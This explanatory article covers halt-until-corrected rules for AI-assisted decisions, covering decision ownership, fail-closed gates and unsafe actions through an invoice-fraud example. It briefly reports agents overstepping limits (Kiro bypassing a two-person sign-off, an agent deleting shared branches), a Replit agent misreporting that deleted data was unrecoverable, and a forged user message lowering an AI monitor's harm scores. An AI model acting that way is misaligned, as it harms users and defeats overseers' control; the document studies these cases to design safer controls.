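# Halt-until-corrected rules for AI-assisted decisions with no defined owner or an unsafe action

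## What is a halt-until-corrected rule?

A halt-until-corrected rule stops an AI-assisted decision when an organisation cannot establish who is responsible for it, or when the proposed action is unsafe. The decision stays halted until someone fixes the problem. An AI-assisted decision is one that an AI system recommends, prepares or carries out within an organisation's process, such as a loan refusal that a model drafts and a clerk signs, or a refund that a software agent issues by itself. These rules belong to AI governance, though much of their vocabulary comes from security engineering and from risk management in banks and industry.

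The rule has four parts. The *trigger* is the condition that starts a halt, here a missing decision owner or an unsafe action. The *halt* prevents the proposed action from taking effect until stated conditions hold. The *correction* is the change that removes the cause, such as appointing an owner or altering the action. The *release* is the recorded decision to end the halt, made only after someone has checked the correction.

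Correcting the cause of a halt should be kept separate from releasing the halted action. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), a paper on controls for high-risk AI agents, makes this distinction explicitly. Under its scheme, passing a stalled case up to someone more senior leaves the action blocked. The block ends only when a reviewer with the right qualifications either settles the problem or takes over the decision, as a policy already on record allows. The log must show who the reviewer was, what they decided and why, and which version of the rule applied. An *override* is an authorised and recorded decision by the reviewer to let the action proceed although the cause of the halt remains.

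Either trigger is enough by itself to halt the action, unlike in a scoring control, which multiplies each risk signal mᵢ by a weight wᵢ and refuses the action once the sum Σwᵢmᵢ reaches a threshold τ. A payment with no owner could still pass a scoring control if the other signals looked good enough. *Trust Is Not a Score* instead requires every applicable check to return 1, and a 0 or an "unknown" from any of them blocks the action. The paper cites a research deployment in which a language model scored each step an AI agent proposed, and the system held anything at 3 out of 10 or above for a human. When the researchers attacked their own system with a forged user message, the mean score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 runs scored below the threshold. Thirty runs is a small test, but the weakness is clear because the model computed the score from the same text that contained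 the forged claim of authority.

"Halt-until-corrected" is a descriptive name for a pattern, not the title of a recognised standard or statute. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. Perez studied stopping in general rather than this rule, but the gap includes the parts that would cover correction and release.

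The closest match to the two triggers comes from outside the law. LUMINA-30's *Executive Stop Decision Brief*, from an independent project, advises executives to consider stopping, pausing or escalating when, among other conditions, no accountable human decision-maker is clearly identifiable or the process may have effects that are hard to reverse. Executives can follow this advice and still decide to carry on. *Anthropic is calling for a pause*, from the personal newsletter sarahusk, describes something closer to a halt-until-corrected rule, in which a stop inside the workflow holds the action until a named person reviews it, weighs the trade-off and accepts accountability.

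### A supplier payment

In an invented example, a company's accounts-payable department, which pays its suppliers, uses an AI assistant to process invoices. The department receives an email, apparently from a regular supplier, saying that the supplier has changed banks. An invoice for $240,000 follows. The assistant recommends updating the supplier's bank details and paying the invoice into the new account. Nobody at the company has confirmed the change with the supplier. The company's register lists an owner for each kind of decision, but the employee listed for this kind has left.

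The proposed action is unsafe because it matches a well-known fraud and nobody has ruled the fraud out. Police and banks class it under business email compromise, which *Business Email Compromise* (2024), a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), defines as a scam on businesses and individuals who carry out legitimate requests to transfer funds. Niamh Davenport of Banking & Payments Federation Ireland explained the usual sequence in The Irish Times' *Businesses lost almost €20m to online fraud over last two years* (2026). The fraudster typically doesn't ask for money in the first email, but claims that the supplier has a new account and asks the business to update its records for future invoices. Later the real supplier sends a real invoice, and the business pays it into the fraudster's account. The company could therefore confirm that the $240,000 invoice is genuine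 and still lose the money.

Irish businesses that fell for email fraud lost €22,000 on average, according to the same article, and Security Point Break's *Fraud, Not Hacking, Drove 2025 Cyber Losses* (2026) gives the FBI's figure for reported business email compromise losses in 2025 as $3.05 billion. Neither figure measures what share of "we have changed banks" emails are fraudulent, and many suppliers who announce a new bank presumably have one. This payment can be called unsafe even if fraud is unlikely, because the assistant's recommendation skips a check that Britain's National Crime Agency and the bank NatWest advise. They tell businesses to ring the genuine supplier on a number they have used before, and never to transfer money until they are satisfied that the details are correct, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *National Crime Agency and NatWest Issue Joint Warning Over Invoice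 Fraud Threat*.

The payment also meets the ownership trigger, because someone who no longer works at the company cannot authorise its spending or answer for it. Confirming the new account by phone would still leave the payment without an owner, and appointing an owner would not confirm the account.

### Owners, gates and defaults

A *decision owner* is the named person who has authority over a particular decision and answers for its outcome. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system in which AI agents run, sets a similar requirement. It holds that high-risk decisions still need "a clearly identifiable authorizing actor", because technical limits on an agent do not settle who is responsible in the real world. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds causal power, its term for the person's ability to stop or change the exact action in question. A *nominal owner* is recorded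 as the owner but lacks the authority, information or time to decide, and the departed employee is an extreme case.

Owning a decision also differs from owning a system. The manager responsible for the assistant's software may have no say over supplier payments. Monash Lens' *Responsible AI is now a governance risk, not an ethics debate* lists "no clear owner for an AI system" among common governance gaps. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Responsible AI governance starts with ownership* draws on its author's career in technology to argue that ownership matters more than the right framework on paper. Both are practitioners' judgments, not based on counts. A company could also name an owner for its AI system and still have nobody who owns the decision about the $240,000 payment.

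A *gate* is a check that permits or halts an action before it takes effect. Gates can fail, for example when a database times out or a field in the register is blank. A *fail-closed* gate blocks the action when the check fails, is missing or gives an unclear answer, while a *fail-open* gate lets the action proceed. A halt-until-corrected rule is fail-closed, so a blank owner field counts as no owner. Under a security requirement on STIG Viewer (2019), a site that reproduces the US military's configuration guides, a failure should follow the same execution path as a refusal, so a function that tests whether a user has authorisation should return "false" when it hits an error.

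Some gates are designed to fail open. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested four gates of this kind on AI agents that call software tools. If a gate's code crashed, the system logged the error and let the agent's original call through. This was meant to avoid *false halts*, which stop an action that was safe and properly owned, when only the gate was at fault. Hypereum Tech, which sells software for coordinating AI agents, took the opposite approach after watching a demonstration of a clinical system whose makers said it would keep processing "with reduced policy checks" if the component enforcing its rules went down. Hypereum's own product halts until that component is back. The company says most AI systems it has examined fail open. It has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells a fail-closed product, but its explanation is believable: web engineers learn to keep a service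 running when part of it stops responding, and they do the same with parts whose whole job is to block actions.

Powered door locks show why neither default is right everywhere. A "fail safe" lock unlocks when the power fails, and a "fail secure" lock stays locked. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) bulletin *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) recommends fail-secure locks for most doors in NIH research buildings, since a power cut would otherwise defeat the security system. The exception is where people need to get in quickly during an emergency. Doors to animal research and biocontainment areas must be fail-secure and still meet the rules on exits.

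The choice between a fail-safe and a fail-secure lock is usually between admitting an intruder and delaying a rescuer. The labels describe the outside of the door, and most products of either type let people walk out, as Greene points out in *Fail safe vs. fail secure*. People often describe the choice, as Hypereum does, as one between letting intruders in and trapping occupants inside, but that is wrong for most locks.

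The word "safe" can mislead here, because a fail-safe lock fails open. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines *fail safe* as failing in a way that prevents damage to specified property, data or life but might allow a security compromise. It defines *fail secure* as failing in a way that preserves the system's secure state but might still cause damage. The designer has to decide which failure is worse. If the payment gate fails open, $240,000 goes to an account that nobody has confirmed, while failing closed makes a supplier wait for its money.

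That wait is tolerable because the payment has a *safe state*, a condition in which a stopped process can remain without causing further harm. The old bank details stay on file, the invoice stays unpaid, and little happens for at least a few days. Engineers try to choose a safe state in advance. NIST's *Fail to Known State* entry describes a system that fails into a predetermined state and preserves enough information to restart with less disruption. The EU AI Act likewise requires that high-risk systems can "come to a halt in a safe state", although Perez complains that legal instruments rarely specify what counts as one. Sometimes stopping does not lead to a safe state. IAPP's *Governing AI that actually listens* gives the hypothetical example of a device that monitors a patient's glucose at 2 a.m. and decides whether to give insulin. Blocking the dose because no one owns the decision could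 injure the patient.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines *operational risk*, for bank capital rules, as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. The supplier payment has examples of each cause: a register that nobody updated (processes), an employee who left (people), an assistant that recommended an unconfirmed change (systems), and possibly a fraudster (external events).

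*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls, and someone has to accept it. For example, a phone call to the supplier can fail to catch a fraud if the person who answers is part of it. BIS's *Principles for Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)* (2023), a summary of the Basel Committee's guidance, says a bank's board should approve a statement of the types and levels of operational risk the bank is willing to assume. A board can set that limit, but it does not approve individual invoices. When a payment has no decision owner, nobody has accepted its residual risk.

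### Warnings, approvals, shutdowns and audits

A warning does not stop the work. The assistant could display a notice that the supplier's bank details are new, and a busy clerk could close it and pay. SAS, a data-analytics company, describes a "parallel stop" that has a similar weakness because it alerts a human while other processes continue. SAS concedes that critical work could go without the oversight it needs.

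A routine approval step holds every case for review, whether or not anything is wrong with it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) makes such a step the default for AI agents that load unverified "skills", or packaged instructions. While an unverified skill is active, a human must approve every irreversible action before the agent takes it. SAS calls this kind of step a static stop, in contrast to a dynamic stop, which pauses the system only when a case meets set criteria. SAS argues for using static stops sparingly because reviewers tire, and may miss the errors in output that is right 90 per cent of the time.

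A halt-until-corrected rule is dynamic in SAS's sense, but it also requires the problem that caused the pause to be corrected before the pause ends. An ordinary approval ends when somebody clicks "accept". If a colleague did that for the supplier payment, the register would still be out of date and the account would still be unconfirmed.

A halt on the supplier payment holds only that payment, and the assistant can go on processing other invoices. An emergency shutdown usually stops an entire running system. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

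A manual shutdown also depends on somebody noticing the danger and acting. Perez describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. A fail-closed gate does not need a bystander to act, because it blocks the action unless the checks pass.

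An audit comes after the action. Akka, which sells software for controlling AI agents, explains that a check outside the path of the action receives a copy of what the agent did. That check can score the action, raise an alert or open a ticket, but the action has already happened. Akka has a commercial interest in checks inside the path, but its point about timing holds regardless. Timing is decisive in invoice fraud because, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, the money has often gone by the time victims realise what has happened. However, an audit can find the departed employee's name in the register before any payment depends on it, whereas the gate finds it only when an invoice arrives.

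## When does a decision have no owner?

A decision can lack an owner even when a record lists one, as with the departed employee in the supplier example. Job titles make this hard to notice because a title like "accounts-payable manager" suggests that one person does the work, has the authority to decide, and answers for the outcome. The decision owner doesn't have to do the work. In the supplier payment, the AI assistant does most of it, a finance manager might have the authority to approve new bank details, and the finance director would have to explain a $240,000 loss to the board.

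It is easy to mistake an assistant's ability to do something, such as change bank details with a login it has been given, for the authority to do it. Bucci and Lu separate what a system can do from the legitimate right to act in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), which develops specifications for digital identity. They hold that an automated system generates no authority of its own and can only exercise authority granted by someone with the right to act. An assistant that recommends a payment exercises no authority, but one that makes the payment acts as a delegate and needs a grant of authority from someone entitled to give it.

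Donna Wilczek of Basware, an invoicing-software company, argues in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that whoever owns a process is accountable for its outcome, even if someone else is closer to it. An executive who approves an AI agent's role is accountable for that design, while an employee who reviews one exception is accountable only for the decision he or she is actually able to make.

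### Five tests of an owner

A decision has an owner if someone passes all five of these tests:

- **Named.** The record identifies a person, not a department, a job title or a mailbox.
- **Authorised for this decision and amount.** Permission to approve invoices up to $50,000 doesn't cover one for $240,000, and permission to pay an invoice doesn't cover a change to the account it goes to.
- **Authorised now.** The person has the authority when the payment goes out, and not only when somebody last updated the register.
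- **Reachable in time.** The person can respond before waiting does more harm than the decision is worth.
- **Informed enough and free to refuse.** The person has the evidence on which the decision turns, and can say no.

A nominal owner is named in the register but fails at least one of the other tests. The gate should treat a decision with only a nominal owner as having no owner.

The requirement to be informed and free comes from moral philosophy. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, holds people morally responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He reads both excuses narrowly, and ignorance doesn't excuse someone who chose not to know or neglected to find out. A manager who approves the supplier payment without opening the file is not informed enough to own the decision, which is a reason to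 halt the payment. Her colleagues could still fairly blame her if the money went missing.

Someone who says "I had no choice" may not have been compelled. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain dislikes both options but still chooses between them. Similarly, the manager is free to refuse a payment if the payment system accepts a refusal and the manager can give one without being punished, even if the supplier may complain or charge interest.

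### Hard cases

The departed employee is named and may once have had authority over the full $240,000, but he isn't authorised now. A team mailbox isn't a named person. CDO Magazine argues that institutions fail when the only owner they can identify is a department, a job title or a committee. Supporters of committees reply that important AI systems need legal, security and business expertise that no single owner has. The magazine agrees that the expertise is needed but doesn't accept that collaboration replaces accountability. A committee could usefully advise on the supplier's new bank details, but an examiner would still ask who approved them.

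Two managers can each believe the other decides. The purchasing manager deals with the supplier and assumes finance checks bank details, while the finance manager assumes purchasing has confirmed whatever the supplier sends. If the register lists only the finance manager and she doesn't know the decision is hers, she isn't informed enough to own it. BSI, the British standards body, reports that most organisations spread responsibility for AI strategy, risk and oversight across roles, which leaves ownership ambiguous. LSI, a British higher-education institution, describes one way this could happen, in which a pilot project that runs on a senior person's informal checks becomes part of daily operations while everyone still treats it as a trial. LSI would move accountability from the project team to an operational owner once a failure could cause material financial loss.

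A reviewer may pass every other test of ownership but be unable to refuse what an AI system proposes. Ko (2026), in *Human, AI, and Organizational Performance (HAOP)*, a workplace-safety framework, calls one version of this "cognitive overrun", in which a worker remains formally accountable for verifying an AI system's output after its speed, volume or ambiguity has exceeded what the worker can verify. Daria Hvizdalova of Make, an automation company, suggested to ITPro that if people approve 99 per cent of what an AI system proposes, the control is probably a rubber stamp. That rate is a reason to look more closely, but not proof, because careful reviewers would also approve 99 per cent of proposals from a very accurate system.

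A vendor can answer for a defect in its software, but that doesn't give it authority over the company's money. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that a company can't outsource accountability by pointing to a contract. However, some companies hire outside firms to run accounts payable, and a named person at such a firm could have delegated authority to pay invoices up to a limit. The company would still need someone of its own to answer for granting that authority and for any payment above the limit.

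In a chain of AI agents, the question of ownership arises at every link. Suppose one agent reads a supplier's email, another updates the bank details and a third pays the invoice. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, another DIF draft, Bucci, Caballero and Karp require each link to pass on no more authority than it holds. They also warn that an agent can combine permissions to do something nobody intended when granting them separately. Permission to update supplier records looks harmless, and so does permission to pay approved invoices, but an agent with both can send $240,000 to a new account. Somebody has to trace the action back to a person who had the authority to allow that combination.

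A decision has no owner if the listed owner is an AI system, because the system has no authority of its own and can't answer for the loss. Bucci and colleagues point out that only the person or institution behind an agent can be sanctioned for its misdeeds. Treating agents like employees doesn't change this. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure* summarises a roundtable on AI in finance where one participant asked whether a bank should regard an agent as a "digital person" with its own permissions and monitoring, but even that proposal mapped the agent to an owner.

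Software can detect some of these cases by checking the register and comparing it with other records. Checking only that the owner field contains a name would miss the case where the named employee has left.

| Recorded owner | What a lookup can detect | What needs human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Departed employee | The name is not on the current staff list | Little, if the staff list is up to date |
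| Team mailbox | The entry does not match one person | Little |
| Two managers | Two names, or none | Whether the one listed manager knows that the decision is hers |
| Reviewer who cannot refuse | At most, an unusually high approval rate | Whether the reviewer has the time, evidence and freedom to say no |
| Vendor | The entry belongs to an outside company | Whether the contract delegates this decision |
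| Chain of AI agents | A missing link, or an expired or excessive permission | Whether anyone meant to allow the combined result |
| AI system | The entry is a software account | Little |

A lookup can therefore halt a payment for lack of an owner, but it can't prove that the payment has one. Even if every record matches, someone may still need to ask the listed owner whether she knows about the decision and could refuse it.

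### Authority that lapses before the action

A check can also be correct when the software makes it but wrong by the time the payment goes out, because the facts have changed in between. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. Bucci and colleagues apply the idea to delegated authority, where the authority somebody checked when granting a permission may no longer exist when an agent uses it.

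Suppose the employee in the supplier example once let the assistant edit supplier records to tidy up old data. The tidying finished in March and the employee left in April, but nobody set an end date for the permission, and the assistant's login renews itself every night. When the email about the new bank arrives in June, the login and the permission both pass their checks. Renewing the login proves that the assistant is the same one, but not that anybody still wants the work done. Bucci and colleagues call the open-ended permission a "standing grant" and its use after the job has finished "ghost execution".

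Bucci and Lu propose a fail-closed check at the moment of action, with exceptions, such as emergency access, that the designers justify in advance. For the supplier payment, the gate would have to look up the owner again just before the money leaves, even if someone checked when the assistant prepared the payment. This narrows the gap between check and action but can't close it, because someone could withdraw permission while the payment is on its way. Bucci and Lu accept this as unavoidable and want organisations to decide beforehand whether an action in progress may finish and how to record it.

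The approval also has to be tied to the exact action. Bucci and colleagues describe a system that digitally signed the permission and the request that used it separately. An attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions. The designers fixed this by using one signature to cover both. A manager's approval of a $240,000 payment should likewise cover the account number, so that changing the account cancels the approval.

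An owner may also become unreachable while keeping formal authority. Bucci and colleagues propose that systems track whether the person who delegated authority to an agent is available as normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive or permanently incapacitated. When the person is asleep or travelling, the agent may continue within limits the person has already set. When the person stops responding, authority passes to a substitute they chose in advance. The proposal is meant partly for older people who rely on agents, and the draft does not say who decides which state a person is in. A company has an easier problem because it can appoint a deputy for each decision without monitoring its staff for signs of impairment.

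The threat model is an editor's draft that lists failures but doesn't count how often they occur. It gives one example from its own field, internet standards. An AI agent and a human wrote a proposal for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets those standards, and submitted it through an open channel. The records showed a valid contributor, but the relevant working group had never authorised the submission.

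### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

Philosophers and social scientists have described decisions without clear owners for over forty years. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the name "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one official morally responsible for a government's decisions when so many officials contribute to them in so many ways. He rejected the usual responses of blaming whoever is at the top or everyone together, and argued for judging each person by what they caused and chose.

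Thompson later rejected the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," which anyone could give when a payment has several approvers. If it excuses one approver, it excuses them all, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act. A clerk who approves the payment is still a cause of the loss even if the next clerk would have approved it too.

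Thompson thinks that some harm exceeds what individuals can fairly be blamed for, even when their shares are added together. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that philosophers declare such shortfalls too quickly, mainly because of the method they use. A halt-until-corrected rule doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because the question of who can decide arises before there is any harm to assign blame for. Thompson's own remedy is also forward-looking. He would appoint specific people to monitor an organisation's structure and change it when it is defective, and he requires them to be knowledgeable and independent, so that neither ignorance nor compulsion excuses them. He admits that it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by adding more people.

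The "responsibility gap" has a different cause. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts with the ordinary case, in which a manufacturer specifies what a machine will do and an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for using it. The specification gives the operator control because it makes the machine predictable. It can't do this for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this and nobody in the building told the lift to do it, so nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

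In a footnote, Matthias considered and dismissed a solution close to a human owner at a gate. Discussing a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, he called it "trivial" to insist that an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility, since the machine exists for places that have no expert. If every machine could have a controlling expert, he added, nobody would need the machine. This argument is persuasive for a remote clinic but much less so for accounts payable. The company has people who can telephone a supplier, and the assistant still saves them work on the many invoices that don't need a call. The gate also gives them a kind of control that the lift's manufacturer lacked, because they can read the assistant's recommendation before any money moves, even if they can't predict it.

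In other cases, someone can be blamed but had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Elish agrees that they made the accident worse, but she objects that newspapers and officials focused on "human error" by the operators, and much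 less on the designers of the control room or the managers who had ignored a recurring fault.

Elish found the same pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. Elish doesn't claim that every automated system produces a crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer took the blame, partly because the software error had been found, after months of inquiry, before the story became public. She writes about public blame, not legal liability, but a company looking for someone to blame for losing $240,000 could easily make the same mistake.

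### Does naming one person close the gap?

Many practitioners treat naming an owner as the solution. "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," Hvizdalova told ITPro. But naming someone can assign blame without giving them control, which creates the crumple zone that Elish describes. Participants at the finance roundtable complained that forcing accountability onto a single owner often puts it on the people least able to control the outcome. A third party paid to publish their discussion, and it reports opinions rather than cases, but Three Mile Island shows that the worry is reasonable.

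Minard and Mellendorf (2026), in *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, argue that giving AI risk a single owner is misguided. They want accountability spread across the organisation, provided that it is explicit and enforced. Catalyst, drawing on a survey of 2,891 European leaders, similarly argues that good governance depends less on naming an owner than on building accountability into decision rights. However, the survey was about how organisations govern inclusive culture, and Catalyst extends the result to AI by analogy.

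Much of this disagreement is about what the person is supposed to own. Nobody could control every risk that AI creates across a large company, so a single owner of "AI risk" would almost certainly be an owner in name only. But a finance manager can refuse a single payment, or hold it until somebody has phoned the supplier, without controlling the AI model. A company can spread the wider work across several teams and still give her the final decision on the $240,000.

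The better reply to the objection is that accountability has to follow the power to change the outcome. Ko would assign it in advance to whoever controls the relevant action, permission, resource or check, instead of letting it fall on the most visible person afterwards. The finance manager is accountable for approving this payment, but if the assistant keeps recommending unconfirmed bank changes, whoever can change its instructions or remove its access is accountable for that. If the manager reports the problem and they don't act, they are responsible for the next bad recommendation, even if her name is on the approval.

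Taken alone, this principle would give organisations an incentive to leave everyone powerless, since nobody would be accountable for a payment that nobody could have stopped. Matthias seems to have a related worry about the powerful. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. A halt-until-corrected rule removes some of the incentive inside a company, because the company can't make a payment that nobody has the power to refuse.

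## When is an action unsafe enough to halt?

A payment can have a real owner and still be unsafe. An action is a candidate for a halt if it could do severe harm, cannot be undone, exceeds the authority someone gave, lacks supporting evidence, or rests on a decision that new facts have made outdated.

Severity and irreversibility determine how much doubt a company should tolerate, but they aren't usually enough by themselves to justify a halt. Companies send large payments every day that they couldn't easily get back, and most of those payments are fine. Missing authority, missing evidence and outdated decisions are defects in a particular action. A missing receipt for a $12 lunch probably isn't worth a halt, but a missing confirmation for a $240,000 payment is.

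### Severity, reversibility and scope

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company scored the harm of its coding agent's actions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The scale combines how bad the harm is with how permanent it is. A halt rule should assess these separately, because sending $5 to the wrong account is permanent but trivial, and a hospital that loses access to its records for only a day still suffers serious harm.

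In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) grade reversibility separately, in five classes. Actions that only read data are in the lowest class, and sending content to outsiders is in the highest. An action counts as exactly reversible only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The supplier payment isn't exactly reversible because the company would need a bank's help to recover the money. Changing the supplier's bank details in the company's own records is reversible until a payment uses them.

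*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates recommendations as fully reversible and moving funds as irreversible. This suggests that the assistant can make any recommendation, as long as the gate comes before the payment.

Reversibility is hard to judge. When Sufi reviewed 148 of his and Waghmare's draft ratings, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 higher. He was mostly approving ratings that an AI had proposed, so these counts don't measure accuracy, but the differences partly reflected assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi put any action their software doesn't recognise in the highest class.

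An agent's own account of what it can undo is unreliable. Huang (2026) recounts in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* how a Replit coding agent deleted 1,206 records from a user's database and told him that he couldn't recover them, although he could. The opposite mistake, claiming that a permanent deletion can be undone, would be more dangerous because a gate that relied on the claim would let the deletion through.

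An action can also exceed what its owner approved, even when the owner could have approved more. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The user might have been entitled to delete both, but hadn't clearly asked for that. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case at Amazon, whose Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. It bypassed a required two-person sign-off and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours.

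### Four failures in one insurance application

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) follows an invented application for commercial property insurance, submission 8871. An AI agent helps decide whether the insurer should "bind" the policy, which commits the insurer to provide cover. The property is insured for $8.2 million, so the insurer's rules require approval from a senior underwriter. Software reads the application and records three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines.

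The agent summarises the three exceptions as "one material issue" and recommends binding. Bhadane and colleagues call this an *ungrounded discharge*, a step that goes ahead on an assessment that the recorded facts don't support. Software can detect this by comparing the summary with the facts, provided the summary hasn't replaced them in the record, but software can't detect whether a well-supported assessment is wrong. The assistant in accounts payable would make the same error if it noted "bank details verified" when the file contained only the email.

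A junior underwriter reads the summary and approves the application. The software accepts her approval, but the insurer's rules don't allow her to approve a property of that value, so this is an *unauthorised commitment*. The correction is to send the case to a senior underwriter.

The senior underwriter reviews all three exceptions and gives a valid approval. Before the insurer binds the policy, an inspection company reports a fourth exception. Binding now would be *stale-decision execution*, because the underwriter approved a case with three exceptions and might not approve one with four. The gate must hold the policy until someone decides again. Under Bhadane and colleagues' design, the old approval stays void even if the inspector later withdraws the fourth exception. A manager's Monday approval of the supplier payment would go stale in the same way if the real supplier rang on Tuesday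 to report that someone had broken into its email.

The insurer also needs a signed statement of what the property is worth. Binding the policy without it would be an *incomplete-evidence discharge*, even if the right person had approved the case and knew about every exception. Possibly no one would notice the missing statement until the customer made a claim.

When an assessment is in doubt, Bhadane and colleagues would let a reversible action proceed under observation but send an irreversible one to a human. If a required document is missing, they would hold even a reversible action. This is sensible only if the required documents matter. An insurer that demanded a signature on every form would halt a lot of harmless work.

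They tested the design by replaying 42 cases they had written themselves. One version of the controller checked each action once, and the other checked again whenever a relevant fact changed. New facts invalidated 15 approvals. The first version missed all 15, while the second held 14 of the actions. The remaining action had already left the system when the facts changed. The second version also sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a human, compared with 5 for the first, and unnecessarily held one of the 15 cases that had nothing wrong with them. The replay shows that the design works as intended, but it shows little about real insurers. As they acknowledge, the comparison was with a controller that checked only once, and an ordinary rule check just before binding would have caught many of the same changes.

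### Unsafe and unknown

Without the statement of values, the insurer can't yet tell whether the property is a bad risk, which is different from knowing that it is. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) propose a way to write rules that preserve this distinction. They argue that organisations usually give AI systems only the positive half of a rule, meaning what to do in the normal case. Experienced staff also know where the rule has failed before and what to find out before applying it.

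A rule should therefore have three parts: a condition under which the action is justified, a concrete case in which it went wrong, and the fact someone must establish before choosing. Li and Zhao call the state before that fact is established a *suspension*. For example, they discuss a customer-service rule to show empathy before discussing a solution. The rule fails when a customer keeps asking for the amount of a refund and gets more sympathy instead. The fact to establish is whether the customer wants sympathy or the refund amount.

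For accounts payable, the positive rule might be to pay any approved invoice to the account on file. The known failure is that a fraudster changes the account before the payment. The missing fact is whether anyone has confirmed the change with the supplier by phone. Naming this fact is more useful than an instruction to "escalate suspicious payments", because the person who receives the case knows what to find out. If the answer were already in a database, the software could look it up without involving anyone.

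Li and Zhao tested only the logic of their proposal. If a rule records whether its positive condition holds and labels everything else "no", a case known to be unsafe gets the same label as a case with a missing fact. Any fixed policy that relies on the label must then treat the two cases alike. A short program confirmed this, but it is true by construction. Li and Zhao report no trial with real staff or AI systems, and they only hypothesize that their rules would reduce both missed and unnecessary escalations.

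A fail-closed gate halts both unsafe and unknown cases, but it can avoid the mistake that Li and Zhao describe by recording which kind it found. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that returns a verdict of allowed, violation or unknown. Their gate blocks both violations and unknowns, and records the verdict. It blocks unknowns because otherwise a fraudster could get paid by making sure that evidence was missing, and a database failure could also let an improper payment through.

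The correction depends on whether the verdict is "unknown" or "known violation". If it is unknown, someone calls the supplier for evidence. If the supplier confirms the new account, that part of the halt can end. If the supplier says it never changed banks, the payment becomes a known violation. The company then has to cancel the change, and nobody should keep looking for evidence that would release the payment.

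A gate should halt only when a fact that the rule lists in advance is unknown. Something is always unknown, so a gate that halted on every unknown would halt every action. For example, a company can pay for goods it has received without knowing whether the supplier will still be in business next year.

### Fixed rules and model judgment

A company can check for unsafe actions with fixed rules or with an AI model that evaluates each action. A fixed rule might halt any payment above $50,000 to an account that the company has used for less than 30 days. An auditor can read the rule, and it gives the same result however persuasive the email requesting the payment is. But a fraudster who learns the limit can ask for $49,000. A model could detect that the tone of the supplier's emails has changed, though it might also make a mistake that nobody can explain.

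Fixed rules are strongest when they depend on facts that can be looked up. *Reason Less, Verify More* found that 78 per cent of one inexpensive AI agent's failures were silent, meaning that the agent broke a policy and the software it used reported no error. Checking each proposed change against the current database could stop such failures. These checks helped when the software would accept any properly formatted request, as payment software might accept any valid account number, but added little when the software already enforced the policy.

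Rules do much worse when the danger depends on intent. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system that uses rules to check AI agents' actions before they take effect. A later paper on the system, also titled *AgentTrust* (2026), reports a test consisting mainly of attacks that depended on meaning instead of recognisable wording. The rules were right 48.1 per cent of the time, while four AI models scored between 83.6 and 85.2 per cent.

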